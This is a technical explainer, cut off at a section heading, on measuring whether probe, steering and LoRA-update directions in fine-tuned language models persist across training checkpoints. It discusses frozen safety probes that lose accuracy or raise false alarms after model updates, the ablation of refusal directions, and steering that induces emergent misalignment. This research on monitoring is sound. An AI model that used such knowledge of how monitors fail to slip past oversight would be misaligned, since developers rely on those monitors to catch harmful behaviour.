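# Testing whether representation directions in fine-tuned models are stable across training checkpoints

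## What a direction is, and what it means for one to persist

Fine-tuning further trains a language model that has already learned from a large body of general text, usually on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. Researchers often describe its effect on the model with a direction, which is a vector in the space of the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) or of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Suppose a team pauses a fine-tuning run at step 100, finds a vector that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and then continues training to step 400. Whether the vector is still the same at step 400, and how the team could tell, depend on how the team obtained the vector and what they want to do with it.

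### Activations, weights and checkpoints

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector from its input and adds it to the old one, and the running sum is called the residual stream. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko, 2026) writes the residual stream's value after layer $\ell$ as $h_\ell(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ is the model's weights. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, has 28 layers and a residual stream of 1,024 numbers per token. Researchers commonly record the activation at the last token of the prompt, by which point the model has processed the whole prompt.

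A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. $\theta_0$ denotes the weights before fine-tuning, and $\theta_t$ denotes the checkpoint at step $t$. For any weight matrix $W$, the cumulative update is $\Delta W_t = W_t - W_0$, and the increment between two checkpoints $s$ and $t$ of the same run is $W_t - W_s$. If the weights move far early in a run and then change direction, the cumulative update still mostly reflects the early steps, even though the latest increment points in a different direction.

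Many fine-tuning runs change $W$ only through a LoRA adapter (short for low-rank adaptation). The original matrix stays frozen, and training adjusts two thin matrices whose product adds to it:

$$W_t = W_0 + B_t A_t ,$$

where $B_t$ has only $r$ columns and $A_t$ only $r$ rows. At $r = 16$, a matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 gets 32,768 trainable numbers in place of about a million. In the extreme case $r = 1$ the product is $ba^\top$, and an input $z$ produces the extra output $b\,(a^\top z)$: always the same direction $b$, in an amount that depends on the input. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) makes this observation about image-generating models, but the algebra is the same for language models.

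### Ways of obtaining a direction

The simplest recipe is the difference of means. Take a set $P$ of prompts that have some property and a contrasting set $N$ that lack it, average the activations on each, and subtract:

$$v_t = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P} h_\ell(x;\theta_t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N} h_\ell(x;\theta_t), \qquad d_t = \frac{v_t}{\lVert v_t\rVert}.$$

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, obtained a direction for brevity by contrasting prompts that ask for a very brief summary with prompts that elicit long answers.

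A probe is a linear classifier trained on the same activations. It predicts the label from $w^\top h + b$. In practice, training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss, a smooth substitute for the classification error. The normalised weight vector $w/\lVert w\rVert$ serves as a direction.

These two recipes can give different directions. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, applied both to Qwen3-0.6B with 400 prompts, half mathematics problems and half factual questions. The two vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 across layers (1 means they point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular). In the middle layers it fell to roughly 0.75, although each vector still separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly there. So even a single checkpoint may not have one correct direction for a concept. Comparisons between checkpoints therefore have to use the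 same recipe throughout, or differences in method will be mixed with changes in the model.

Another method compares two models by averaging $h_\ell(x;\theta_t) - h_\ell(x;\theta_0)$ over the same set of prompts. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) computes this difference during reinforcement learning, running the current model and a frozen copy of the original on identical tokens. The result describes what training changed, and the prompts don't need labels.

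Weight directions come from the matrices themselves. One can treat the whole cumulative update as a single long vector, or break it into parts by singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W_t = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0 .$$

Each $v_i$ is a unit vector in the matrix's input space, each $u_i$ is a unit vector in its output space, and $\sigma_i$ measures how much of the update that pair accounts for. *Watch the Weights* (2025) takes the leading $u_i$ as the main directions of change and uses them to monitor and steer fine-tuned models. How well these directions summarize the update varies from run to run. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which compares two endpoints of reinforcement learning on code, the top ten singular values explain only 10 to 19% of the variance of each layer's weight difference. A leading singular vector of that difference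 could be stable and still describe little of what training changed.

### From a weight change to an activation change

For a single matrix the link between the two kinds of direction is exact. On an input $z$, the update changes the output by $\Delta W z = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i (v_i^\top z)$, a shift along the output-side vectors $u_i$ in amounts that depend on $z$. For a whole network the link holds only to first order. If $\delta\theta$ is a small change of all the weights, the activation on input $x$ shifts by an amount $\Delta h_\ell(x)$ that is roughly linear in it:

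$$\Delta h_\ell(x) \approx J_\ell(x)\,\delta\theta ,$$

where $J_\ell(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the activation with respect to each weight. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko call the right-hand side the pushforward of the weight change, and propose its average over prompts as a candidate for steering the model; on a half-billion-parameter model, one gradient step gave a vector with a cosine of 0.58 to an independently built steering vector.

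There are good reasons not to expect a perfect match. The derivatives depend on $x$, so one weight change produces a different shift on every prompt. A difference of means also keeps only the part of the shift that the two prompt sets do not share:

$$v_{\text{after}} - v_{\text{before}} \;\approx\; \operatorname*{mean}_{x\in P}\big[J_\ell(x)\,\delta\theta\big] - \operatorname*{mean}_{x\in N}\big[J_\ell(x)\,\delta\theta\big].$$

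If an update moves every activation by the same vector, both means shift equally and their difference stays the same, even if the model now behaves differently. Subtracting the model's activations before the update from those after it, on the same prompts, would recover that vector.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further gap between changing a network's weights and shifting its activations. Most modern language models contain blocks of the form $W_d\,m$ with $m = \phi(W_g h)\odot W_u h$, where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. To first order, a small shift of the input $h$ and small changes to $W_g$ and $W_u$ alter the output through the same two paths. A change to the last matrix, $W_d$, adds a term, $(\Delta W_d)\,m$, that shifting the input does not produce. Adding a vector after the block can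 make up for the missing term. This is one reason why a direction's definition includes where researchers measure or apply it.

### Steering and ablation

To find out whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers intervene on it while the model runs. Steering adds the unit vector $d$ to the activations with some strength $\alpha$, and ablation projects it out:

$$\text{steering: } h' = h + \alpha d, \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } h' = h - d\,(d^\top h).$$

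After ablation, the activation has no component along $d$, so $d^\top h' = 0$. Glass and colleagues also describe how to make an ablation permanent by replacing every matrix $W$ that writes into the residual stream with $W - dd^\top W$. This has the same effect because $Wz - d\,(d^\top Wz) = (W - dd^\top W)z$. Any later training then starts from weights that were changed using an activation direction found at one checkpoint.

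### Three claims that "stable" can make

Decodability means that a linear classifier can still pick out the concept from the activations at the later checkpoint. The classifier may be a new one, fitted to that checkpoint.

Directional stability means that the old vector, in the same coordinates and without refitting, still carries the concept.

Causal stability means that steering along the old vector, or ablating it, still changes behaviour in the same way. Nabi uses nearly the same categories, but the last one, mechanistic stability, is more demanding because it requires the same computation to implement the distinction. Intervening on one vector is not enough to establish this.

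*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) calls a probe "refit" if researchers train it anew at each checkpoint and "frozen" if they train it once and then apply it unchanged. Success with a refit probe is evidence only that the information is decodable at that checkpoint, while a frozen probe tests whether the old vector still decodes it.

For example, suppose four prompts have two-dimensional activations, and training between steps 100 and 400 rotates every activation by 90 degrees. The difference of means is $d_{100} = (1, 0)$ at step 100 and $d_{400} = (0, 1)$ at step 400. An activation's score is its projection onto a direction.

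| Prompt | Activation, step 100 | Score on $d_{100}$ | Activation, step 400 | Score on $d_{100}$ | Score on $d_{400}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (2, 0.5) | 2 | (−0.5, 2) | −0.5 | 2 |
| Harmful B | (2, −0.5) | 2 | (0.5, 2) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Harmless A | (−2, 0.5) | −2 | (−0.5, −2) | −0.5 | −2 |
| Harmless B | (−2, −0.5) | −2 | (0.5, −2) | 0.5 | −2 |

At step 400, a new classifier separates the prompts as well as before, so decodability holds. But the old vector gives harmful and harmless prompts the same pair of scores, so directional stability has failed completely, and a classifier built on that vector performs at chance.

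After a turn of 60 degrees, the cosine between the old and new directions drops to 0.5, yet the old vector still sorts all four prompts correctly, with the narrowest score falling from 2 to about 0.57. A low cosine therefore does not prove that the old vector has stopped working. Nabi compared the original Qwen3-0.6B with a public version of it trained by GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method common in work on reasoning, and found that the two models' difference-of-means directions had an average cosine of only 0.453. A freshly trained probe still reached an AUROC of 1.00 on the later model (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance). These results are good evidence that the information could still be decoded and that the best-fitting direction moved. They don't show whether the old vector would still have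 sorted the prompts, because each vector in the cosine was fitted to its own model. There is also some doubt about what the direction represents, since a classifier that used only the words of the prompts reached an AUROC of 0.99.

Causal stability can fail while the other two hold. Suppose the activations in the table stay the same, but the later layers change so that refusal depends on the second coordinate instead of the first. The old vector still sorts the prompts exactly as before, but adding it no longer affects refusal. Results from real models also show that what a probe can find may differ from what the model does. Ravulapalli and Chadha report that in gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a probe identified the item a prompt had paired with a given name in 73% of the trials where the model answered wrongly. They add that this result does not show where the model's computation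 goes wrong.

### Who needs the answer

Monitoring is the most immediate reason to test whether directions persist. A developer may train a probe to flag harmful requests, then update the model and keep using the same probe. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes for four safety-related properties on two open models and tested them after twelve kinds of update. Each combination of model, property, update, layer and random seed counted as one case. Compressing the weights to lower numerical precision reduced AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 0.8 to 3.3% of cases, while fine-tuning with LoRA or its variants did so in 43 to 54%. Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the loss in the 42 cases checked, so for the most part the concept had stayed decodable and the old vector had gone out of date. The share of cases with a loss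 of at least 0.05 ranged from 57% for probes that detect personal information to 8% for those that separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result on Qwen2.5-3B, where standard probes lost roughly 8 to 10 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) after fine-tuning on refusals.

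A monitor can fail even when its vector still ranks prompts correctly. If every activation in the table moved by 3 along $d_{100}$, harmful prompts would still score above harmless ones, but all four would score above a threshold of zero. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this on public model updates, with a threshold set to flag 1% of benign prompts. The false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst of 18 comparisons, while AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison. Someone running a deployed monitor has to check the threshold as well as the direction.

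Researchers who monitor a model during training rely on a similar assumption. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) applies one frozen truth probe to a series of fine-tuned checkpoints and reports how far it drifts. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) includes the probe's score in the training objective. In separate regimes, the probe stays frozen, keeps updating, or is retrained from scratch after each model update. In pre-training, where the weights change much more, *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) finds that a probe from step 200,000 still predicts benchmark performance at the final checkpoint with an AUROC of about 0.75. But another probe design's AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.56 when the probe was applied to later checkpoints.

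People also reuse steering vectors, which requires causal stability rather than decodability. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) extracts a vector from one 1.5-billion-parameter model and applies it unchanged to two others of the same architecture. Glass and colleagues found that refusal partly returned in models from which they had ablated it, so they advise re-validating steered behaviour after further training.

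Finally, a researcher may use a direction to explain a fine-tune, claiming that training made essentially one change and that the direction captures it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trains models on the output of a steered model and finds, at several checkpoints in the first 1,000 steps, that their activations come to shift along the original steering vector. Many of the studies that look for such a direction concern emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. A model trained only on insecure code, for instance, may afterwards give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) takes the mean activation difference between a narrowly fine-tuned model and its base on identical prompts, adds it to the base model, and studies the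 misalignment that results. A vector extracted from the finished model can explain the whole fine-tune only if it already had the same effect at the earlier checkpoints.

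## How the similarity of two directions is measured

Researchers usually check whether a direction still points the same way at a later checkpoint before testing whether it still has the same function. Most report a cosine similarity, which depends on whether they keep its sign, which coordinates they use, and whether they compare single vectors or something larger.

### Cosine similarity and its sign

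For two nonzero vectors $v$ and $w$, cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(v,w)=\frac{v^\top w}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}.$$

Suppose a direction is $(0.8, 0.6)$ at step 100 and $(0.6, 0.8)$ at step 400. Both vectors have length 1, so the cosine is $0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96$, an angle of about 16 degrees. The angle can be fairly large even when the cosine is high. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to about 26 degrees, and 0.7 to about 46. The square of the cosine is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, so at a cosine of 0.7, about half of the later vector's squared length comes from its component perpendicular to the earlier one.

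The cosine ignores length. If a difference-of-means vector doubles in length between two checkpoints without changing direction, the cosine is 1, but adding the raw vector with the same coefficient now shifts the activations twice as far. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that some published steering methods normalise their vectors and others don't, so equal coefficients can produce unequal shifts. Reporting the norms with the cosine therefore helps.

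Whether to keep the sign depends on what the vector is for. If adding $d$ makes a model refuse more often, adding $-d$ should make it refuse less, so a cosine of −1 between two steering vectors means that they push in opposite directions. For the same reason, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, represent a concept by only the positive multiples of a vector. Ablation subtracts the projection $d\,(d^\top h)$, which is the same for $d$ and $-d$, so only the line through $d$ matters. Yao and colleagues take an example from Arditi and colleagues (2024), who used one difference-of-means vector for refusal in both ways. Its sign and length mattered when they added it at full length in one experiment, but not when they projected out its normalised version in another.

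The sign of an individual singular vector is arbitrary. Since $u_i v_i^\top = (-u_i)(-v_i)^\top$, software may return either pair, so we compare $u_i$ or $v_i$ alone by absolute cosine. However, the sign of $u_i$ relative to $v_i$ is meaningful. If further training turned an update $\Delta W$ into $-\Delta W$, the absolute cosines would be 1 for both vectors, even though the update had reversed. The product of the signed cosines, $\cos(u_i,u_i')\cos(v_i,v_i')$, would be −1, which distinguishes a reversed update from an unchanged one.

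### From single vectors to subspaces

A concept or an update may occupy several dimensions, and then the natural comparison is between subspaces. Researchers can take the span of the top $r$ singular vectors of an update, for example, or the span of the first $k$ training steps, as Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko do. Let $U$ and $V$ be matrices whose $r$ columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning each subspace. The singular values $c_1 \ge \dots \ge c_r$ of $U^\top V$ are the cosines of the principal angles. $c_1$ is the largest cosine that a vector in one subspace can have with a vector in the other, $c_2$ is the largest after setting that pair aside and looking only at vectors perpendicular to it, and so on. Subspace overlap is the mean of their squares:

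$$\text{overlap}(U,V)=\frac1r\sum_{i=1}^r c_i^2=\frac1r\lVert U^\top V\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

In three-dimensional space, the plane spanned by $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ shares an axis with the plane spanned by $(1,0,0)$ and $(0, 0.5, 0.866)$. Their principal angles are 0 and 60 degrees, so their overlap is $(1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625$. In four or more dimensions, two planes whose principal angles are both about 38 degrees have the same overlap but no direction in common. Only the individual angles distinguish the two pairs of planes. With $r = 1$, overlap is the squared cosine, so a cosine of 0.7 and an overlap of 0.49 describe the same pair of vectors.

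Subspaces are often safer to compare than single singular vectors, which can swap or mix after a very small change in the matrix. Consider

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1.01&0&0\\0&0.99&0\\0&0&0.2\end{pmatrix},$$

whose leading singular vector is $(1,0,0)$. If training changes the first two diagonal entries to 0.99 and 1.01, the leading vector becomes $(0,1,0)$. The cosine between old and new is 0, although no entry moved by more than 0.02. Or suppose the diagonal stays put and training adds 0.05 at the two off-diagonal positions in the upper left block. The leading vector then turns by an angle $\theta$ with

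$$\tan 2\theta=\frac{2\times 0.05}{1.01-0.99}=5,$$

which is about 39 degrees, for a cosine of 0.77. In both cases the top two singular vectors still span the same plane, and the overlap is 1. With singular values of 2 and 1 in place of 1.01 and 0.99, the same addition would have turned the leading vector by less than 3 degrees.

A low cosine between the leading singular vectors of two checkpoints is hard to interpret without knowing the gap between the singular values. Matching each old vector to the most similar new one can correct for vectors that have swapped order, but not for new vectors that are mixtures of the old ones. Comparing the subspaces spanned by the top $r$ vectors has a similar problem, because if singular values $r$ and $r+1$ are nearly equal, a small change can replace the last included vector with the first excluded one.

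Subspace comparisons of adapters go back to the paper that introduced them. Hu and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, trained adapters on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, and decomposed the factor $A$ of each. They compared the top $i$ input-side directions of one adapter with the top $j$ of another by

$$\phi(i,j)=\frac{\lVert U_i^\top V_j\rVert_F^2}{\min(i,j)} ,$$

which equals 1 when the smaller subspace lies entirely inside the larger. Between an adapter of rank 8 and one of rank 64, trained from the same base model, the top direction overlapped by more than 0.5, while most of the others did not overlap significantly. They then trained two rank-64 adapters from different random seeds and put the result next to the same plot for two random Gaussian matrices. The two seeds had some leading directions in common, more for the query matrix than for the value matrix, and the random matrices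 had none.

This control is useful because it shows that the size of the matrices alone did not produce the overlap. But random matrices share no training history, so they are a weak comparison for two checkpoints of one run. The paper's appendix also contains an error in the formula relating $\phi$ to the projection metric $d$, a standard distance between subspaces. With $p=\min(i,j)$, the correct relation is $\phi = 1 - d^2/p$. The appendix prints $(1-d^2)/p$, which would give two identical subspaces a similarity of only $1/p$.

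### LoRA factors and their product

Decomposing $A$ alone has a further problem, which is that many different pairs of factors give the same update. For any invertible $r\times r$ matrix $R$,

$$BA=(BR)(R^{-1}A).$$

*Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) uses this identity to argue that cosines between $A$ matrices, or between $B$ matrices, can mislead. With $R=-I$, both factors change sign, so each has a cosine of −1 with its original value, but the model is unchanged. At rank 2, $R$ can swap the two rows of $A$ and the two columns of $B$. If the rows of $A$ are perpendicular, the cosine between the old and new $A$, flattened into vectors, is 0.

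The paper's remedy is to compare the subspaces that the factors span, using the overlap defined above. The full row space of $A$ is indeed the same for every $R$. The leading directions within it are not, and they need not be the leading directions of the update either. Take

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&10\end{pmatrix},\quad A=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad BA=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

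The leading direction of $A$ is the first coordinate, while the leading direction of $BA$ is the second. So when $i$ is smaller than the adapter's rank, the $\phi$ that Hu and colleagues used describes one factor and may not describe the update.

Overlap can also miss a real change, because two updates can have the same input and output subspaces but compute different functions. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* therefore goes too far in treating modules whose subspaces align as functionally aligned. For example, suppose one adapter has $B=A=I$, the 2-by-2 identity, and another has the same $B$ but an $A$ with its rows swapped. Their input subspaces are the same, as are their output subspaces, but the first update maps $(x, y)$ to $(x, y)$ and the second maps it to $(y, x)$. The cosine between the two products $BA$ is 0.

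That leaves the product itself as the thing to compare:

$$\cos(\Delta W,\Delta W')=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Delta W^\top \Delta W')}{\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F\,\lVert\Delta W'\rVert_F}.$$

This is ordinary cosine similarity with each matrix written out as one long vector. Computing it doesn't require building the large matrices, because the numerator equals $\operatorname{tr}\big[(B^\top B')(A'A^\top)\big]$, which involves only $r\times r$ matrices.

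For rank one, where $\Delta W = ba^\top$, the formula separates:

$$\cos(ba^\top,\,b'a'^\top)=\cos(b,b')\,\cos(a,a').$$

If each factor has a cosine of 0.7 with its later version, the update as a whole has a cosine of $0.7\times0.7=0.49$, so the same two checkpoints can look moderately stable when the factors are plotted and much less stable when the product is. If both factors flip sign, the formula correctly gives $(-1)(-1)=1$, because the update is unchanged. The absolute cosines of the factors are well defined here because only scale and sign are free at rank one. The cosine of $b$ shows whether the adapter still writes the same output direction, and the cosine of $a$ shows whether the same inputs still trigger it.

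### Centring, whitening and the choice of coordinates

The attention mechanism compares a query vector with a key vector for each pair of tokens, and the original network's query and key matrices have the same freedom as LoRA factors. Yao and colleagues note that multiplying the query matrix by any invertible $\Lambda$ and the key matrix by $\Lambda^{-\top}$, the transpose of its inverse, doesn't change the model's output. Cosines inside the query or key space therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. This problem remains in models that encode word order by rotating queries and keys, although fewer choices of $\Lambda$ work. The operation doesn't change the residual stream, so it doesn't affect cosines between residual stream directions.

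Even in the residual stream, steering vectors and probe weights respond differently to a change of coordinates. If every activation $h$ becomes $Ah$, a steering vector $v$ becomes $Av$, but a probe $w$ must become $A^{-\top}w$ to keep producing the same scores. For example, stretching the first coordinate tenfold turns the steering vector $v = (1,1)$ into $(10,1)$ and the probe $w = (1,1)$ into $(0.1,1)$. Their cosine falls from 1 to 0.20, although neither has changed its function. The cosine between a probe and a difference of means therefore depends partly on the scale of the coordinates. For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best linear classifier has weights $\Sigma^{-1}v$, where $v$ is the difference of means. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ may account for part of the gap that Nabi found between the two recipes at a single checkpoint.

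Centring means subtracting an average before taking the cosine. The activations $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$ have a cosine of 0.98, mostly because they share a large first coordinate. Subtracting their mean, $(10,0)$, changes the cosine to −1. A difference of means doesn't need centring, because shared offsets cancel. When comparing activations across checkpoints, researchers must choose which mean to subtract. Subtracting each checkpoint's own mean removes any shift that training applied to all prompts, while subtracting the earlier checkpoint's mean from both keeps that shift, which someone maintaining a monitor with a fixed threshold would want.

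Whitening also removes differences in scale. It multiplies each vector by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix, so that the data vary equally in every direction. The cosine is then computed as usual. For example, suppose two directions are $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated with variances 100 and 1. Whitening turns the directions into $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and their cosine drops from 0.98 to 0.

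The best-known argument for doing this comes from Park and colleagues. A language model scores each possible next word $y$ in a context $x$ by the dot product of a context vector $\lambda(x)$ and a word vector $\gamma(y)$, called an unembedding vector. Replacing every $\gamma$ by $A\gamma+\beta$, for some constant vector $\beta$, and every $\lambda$ by $A^{-\top}\lambda$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The training objective depends only on those probabilities, so it can't single out one inner product as correct. Park and colleagues propose to choose one by meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, as English-to-French and male-to-female can, and they require such concepts to be perpendicular. Under the further assumption that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one such concept says nothing about the value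 of the other, they derive the inner product from the covariance of the unembedding vectors. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) writes it as

$$\langle\gamma,\gamma'\rangle=\gamma^\top\Sigma_\gamma^{-1}\gamma' ,$$

and *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives the equivalent recipe of whitening by $\Sigma_\gamma^{-1/2}$ and then taking the ordinary dot product. The same inner product maps a concept's word-side vector, which acts as a probe, to its context-side vector, which works for steering. It follows that the matching formula for two steering vectors contains $\Sigma_\gamma$ itself and not its inverse, which is easy to get wrong.

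A web essay, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, criticises the evidence for this geometry. After whitening Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors, it found that words for joy were spread around zero on the sadness axis, though one would expect negative values. Categories made of random words ("toaster", "penguin") looked just as perpendicular as real ones, and so did concepts built from an untrained, random unembedding matrix. This happens because whitening pushes the vocabulary's vectors apart regardless of their meaning, and random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. One commenter replied that the plots may not be informative about perpendicularity, because their axes are averages over the plotted categories. Either way, a whitened cosine near 0 is poor evidence that two concepts are unrelated.

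There is also a case for using ordinary coordinates. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) points out that rescaling activations unevenly changes how gradient descent behaves, and that networks trained from different random starts develop similar large principal components (the directions in which activations vary most). So the scale of the coordinates isn't arbitrary in practice, even though the training objective does not determine it.

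For two checkpoints of one run, the unwhitened cosine seems the better default, because a frozen probe or a reused steering vector has to work in the model's actual coordinates. Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of one trained model is a fact about that model, but ask anyone who makes a broader claim to show that it holds across seeds and training runs. A whitened cosine can be a useful second measure if the same matrix is used at both checkpoints. With separate matrices, an unchanged direction can appear to have moved. For example, the vector $(1,1)$ has a cosine of 0.77 with itself when it is whitened with variances of 1 and 1 at one checkpoint and 100 and 1 at the next. Estimating a covariance matrix from activations also takes more prompts than most studies use. Nabi's 400 prompts in 1,024 dimensions, for instance, give a matrix with no inverse.

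### Measures of the whole representation

Some measures compare all the activations at two checkpoints without first choosing a direction. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses two of them to compare models fine-tuned on clean data with models fine-tuned on corrupted data. One is per-example cosine: run the same text through both models, centre the activations, take the cosine between the two vectors for that text, and average over texts. The other is linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing neural networks. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the centred activations from the two models, with one row per text. Then

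$$\operatorname{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

The numerator equals the dot product of $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ after each is flattened into a vector. Each matrix contains the similarity between every pair of texts' activations in one model. CKA therefore measures whether texts with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other, without directly comparing activations across the models.

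Per-example cosine and CKA give different results when training rotates every activation by the same amount. In the earlier example of four prompts, every per-example cosine is 0 after the 90-degree turn and 0.5 after the 60-degree turn, matching the cosine between the old and new directions. CKA is 1 in both cases because the prompts keep their positions relative to one another. CKA can therefore be near 1 even when directional stability is completely lost.

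This insensitivity is easy to overlook because cosine and CKA are both invariant to rotation, but in different senses. The cosine between two directions stays the same if both checkpoints rotate together. CKA also stays the same if only the later checkpoint rotates, which is the change that makes an old probe fail. One can try to estimate the rotation that best aligns the two sets of activations and undo it before taking the cosine. A high value then supports the weaker claim that the direction is the same up to a rotation. The prompts used to fit the rotation should be different from those used for the test.

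CKA can also stay high when the concept has vanished. Suppose the activations vary along two uncorrelated coordinates, with a variance of 100 along one that has nothing to do with the concept and a variance of 1 along the one that carries it. If training erases the second coordinate entirely, CKA is

$$\frac{100^2}{\sqrt{100^2+1^2}\times 100}\approx 0.99995 .$$

Per-example cosine is only slightly better. When a typical activation changes from $(10,1)$ to $(10,0)$, the cosine between the two is 0.995, even though the second component has disappeared. Directions with large variance dominate both measures, and a concept that matters for safety may have very little variance.

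Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, removes this dependence on variance because its score stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure with this property gives every pair of representations the same score once the activations have at least as many dimensions as there are examples. With 400 prompts and 1,024 dimensions, CCA would give the same score whether the model was unchanged or completely different.

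*Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) proposes pointwise normalized kernel alignment, which gives each example its own similarity score. Researchers can use it to find which prompts' representations changed, but like CKA, it ignores rotation.

### The local cosine along a training run

With many checkpoints from one run, researchers can also ask when the weights change course. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, do this with a measure taken from Turner and colleagues (2025). Let $w_t$ be an adapter vector at step $t$. The local cosine compares the displacement from $w_t$ back to an earlier step with the displacement from $w_t$ forward to a later one:

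$$c_t=\cos\big(w_{t-k}-w_t,\;\,w_{t+k}-w_t\big).$$

Because one displacement points backwards, a straight path gives −1 and a complete reversal gives +1. If the vector moves from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ and then to $(1,1)$, the displacements from $(1,0)$ are $(-1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so this right-angled turn gives 0. Equivalently, $c_t$ is minus the cosine between the increments before and after step $t$. Rao and colleagues used $k=5$ on adapters for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and left out displacements shorter than 0.0035, which could point almost anywhere because of noise.

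A sharp turn by this measure may change the direction of the weight vector only slightly. If $w_t = (10,0)$ after a straight run and the next displacement is $(0,1)$, the local cosine jumps from −1 to 0, while the cosine between $w_t$ and $w_{t+k}$ is still 0.995. Conversely, if each displacement turns by 5 degrees relative to the last, the local cosine stays at −0.996, even though after 18 such turns in the same direction the weights are moving at right angles to their original course. The local cosine can also peak without a turn. When the weights only jitter independently around a fixed point, the two displacements share the same error in $w_t$, so in many dimensions the local cosine is near +0.5.

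Rao and colleagues computed the measure separately for $A$ and $B$, so it shows how each factor moved but not how their product moved. One can apply the same formula to the products $B_tA_t$. The choice of $k$ also matters because a short window picks up noise from individual training steps, while a long one can average away a brief change in direction.

### The measures compared

| Measure | What leaves it unchanged | How it can mislead |
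|---|---|---|
| Signed cosine of two directions | Changes of length | A low value may suggest that the old vector has stopped working when it still sorts the prompts |
| Absolute cosine | Changes of length and sign | A reversed steering vector or update scores 1 |
| Cosine of leading singular vectors | Changes in the singular values that keep their order | Near-equal singular values can make a tiny change look like a new direction |
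| Subspace overlap | The choice of basis, and how strongly the update uses each direction | Two different updates can have an overlap of 1 on both the input and output sides |
| Cosine of LoRA factors | Positive rescaling of a factor | Factors can look different although the update is the same |
| Cosine of products $BA$ | Any $R$ inserted between the factors, and overall positive scale | The largest singular values dominate, so a change in a weaker component barely registers |
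| Whitened cosine | Linear changes of coordinates, if the covariance changes with them | A fixed vector seems to move if each checkpoint has its own covariance, and opposite concepts can look unrelated |
| Per-example cosine, centred | A shift common to all prompts | Variation unrelated to the concept can keep it high |
| CKA | Rotation and uniform scaling of either checkpoint | It can stay near 1 when an old probe fails or a low-variance concept disappears |
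| Local cosine | The starting point of the run, and the overall scale of the path | Slow turning looks straight, and jitter can look like a partial reversal |

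## What to expect from chance, shared history and estimation error

A cosine of 0.3 between the directions found at steps 100 and 400 may be strong evidence of persistence or no evidence at all, depending on the null distribution, which is the distribution of values the same measurement would give if the claim under test were false. Several null distributions are possible because the claim can be false in several ways. The two vectors may have nothing in common, they may share only the early training steps, or they may be no more similar than any two vectors produced by the same procedure.

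### Random vectors

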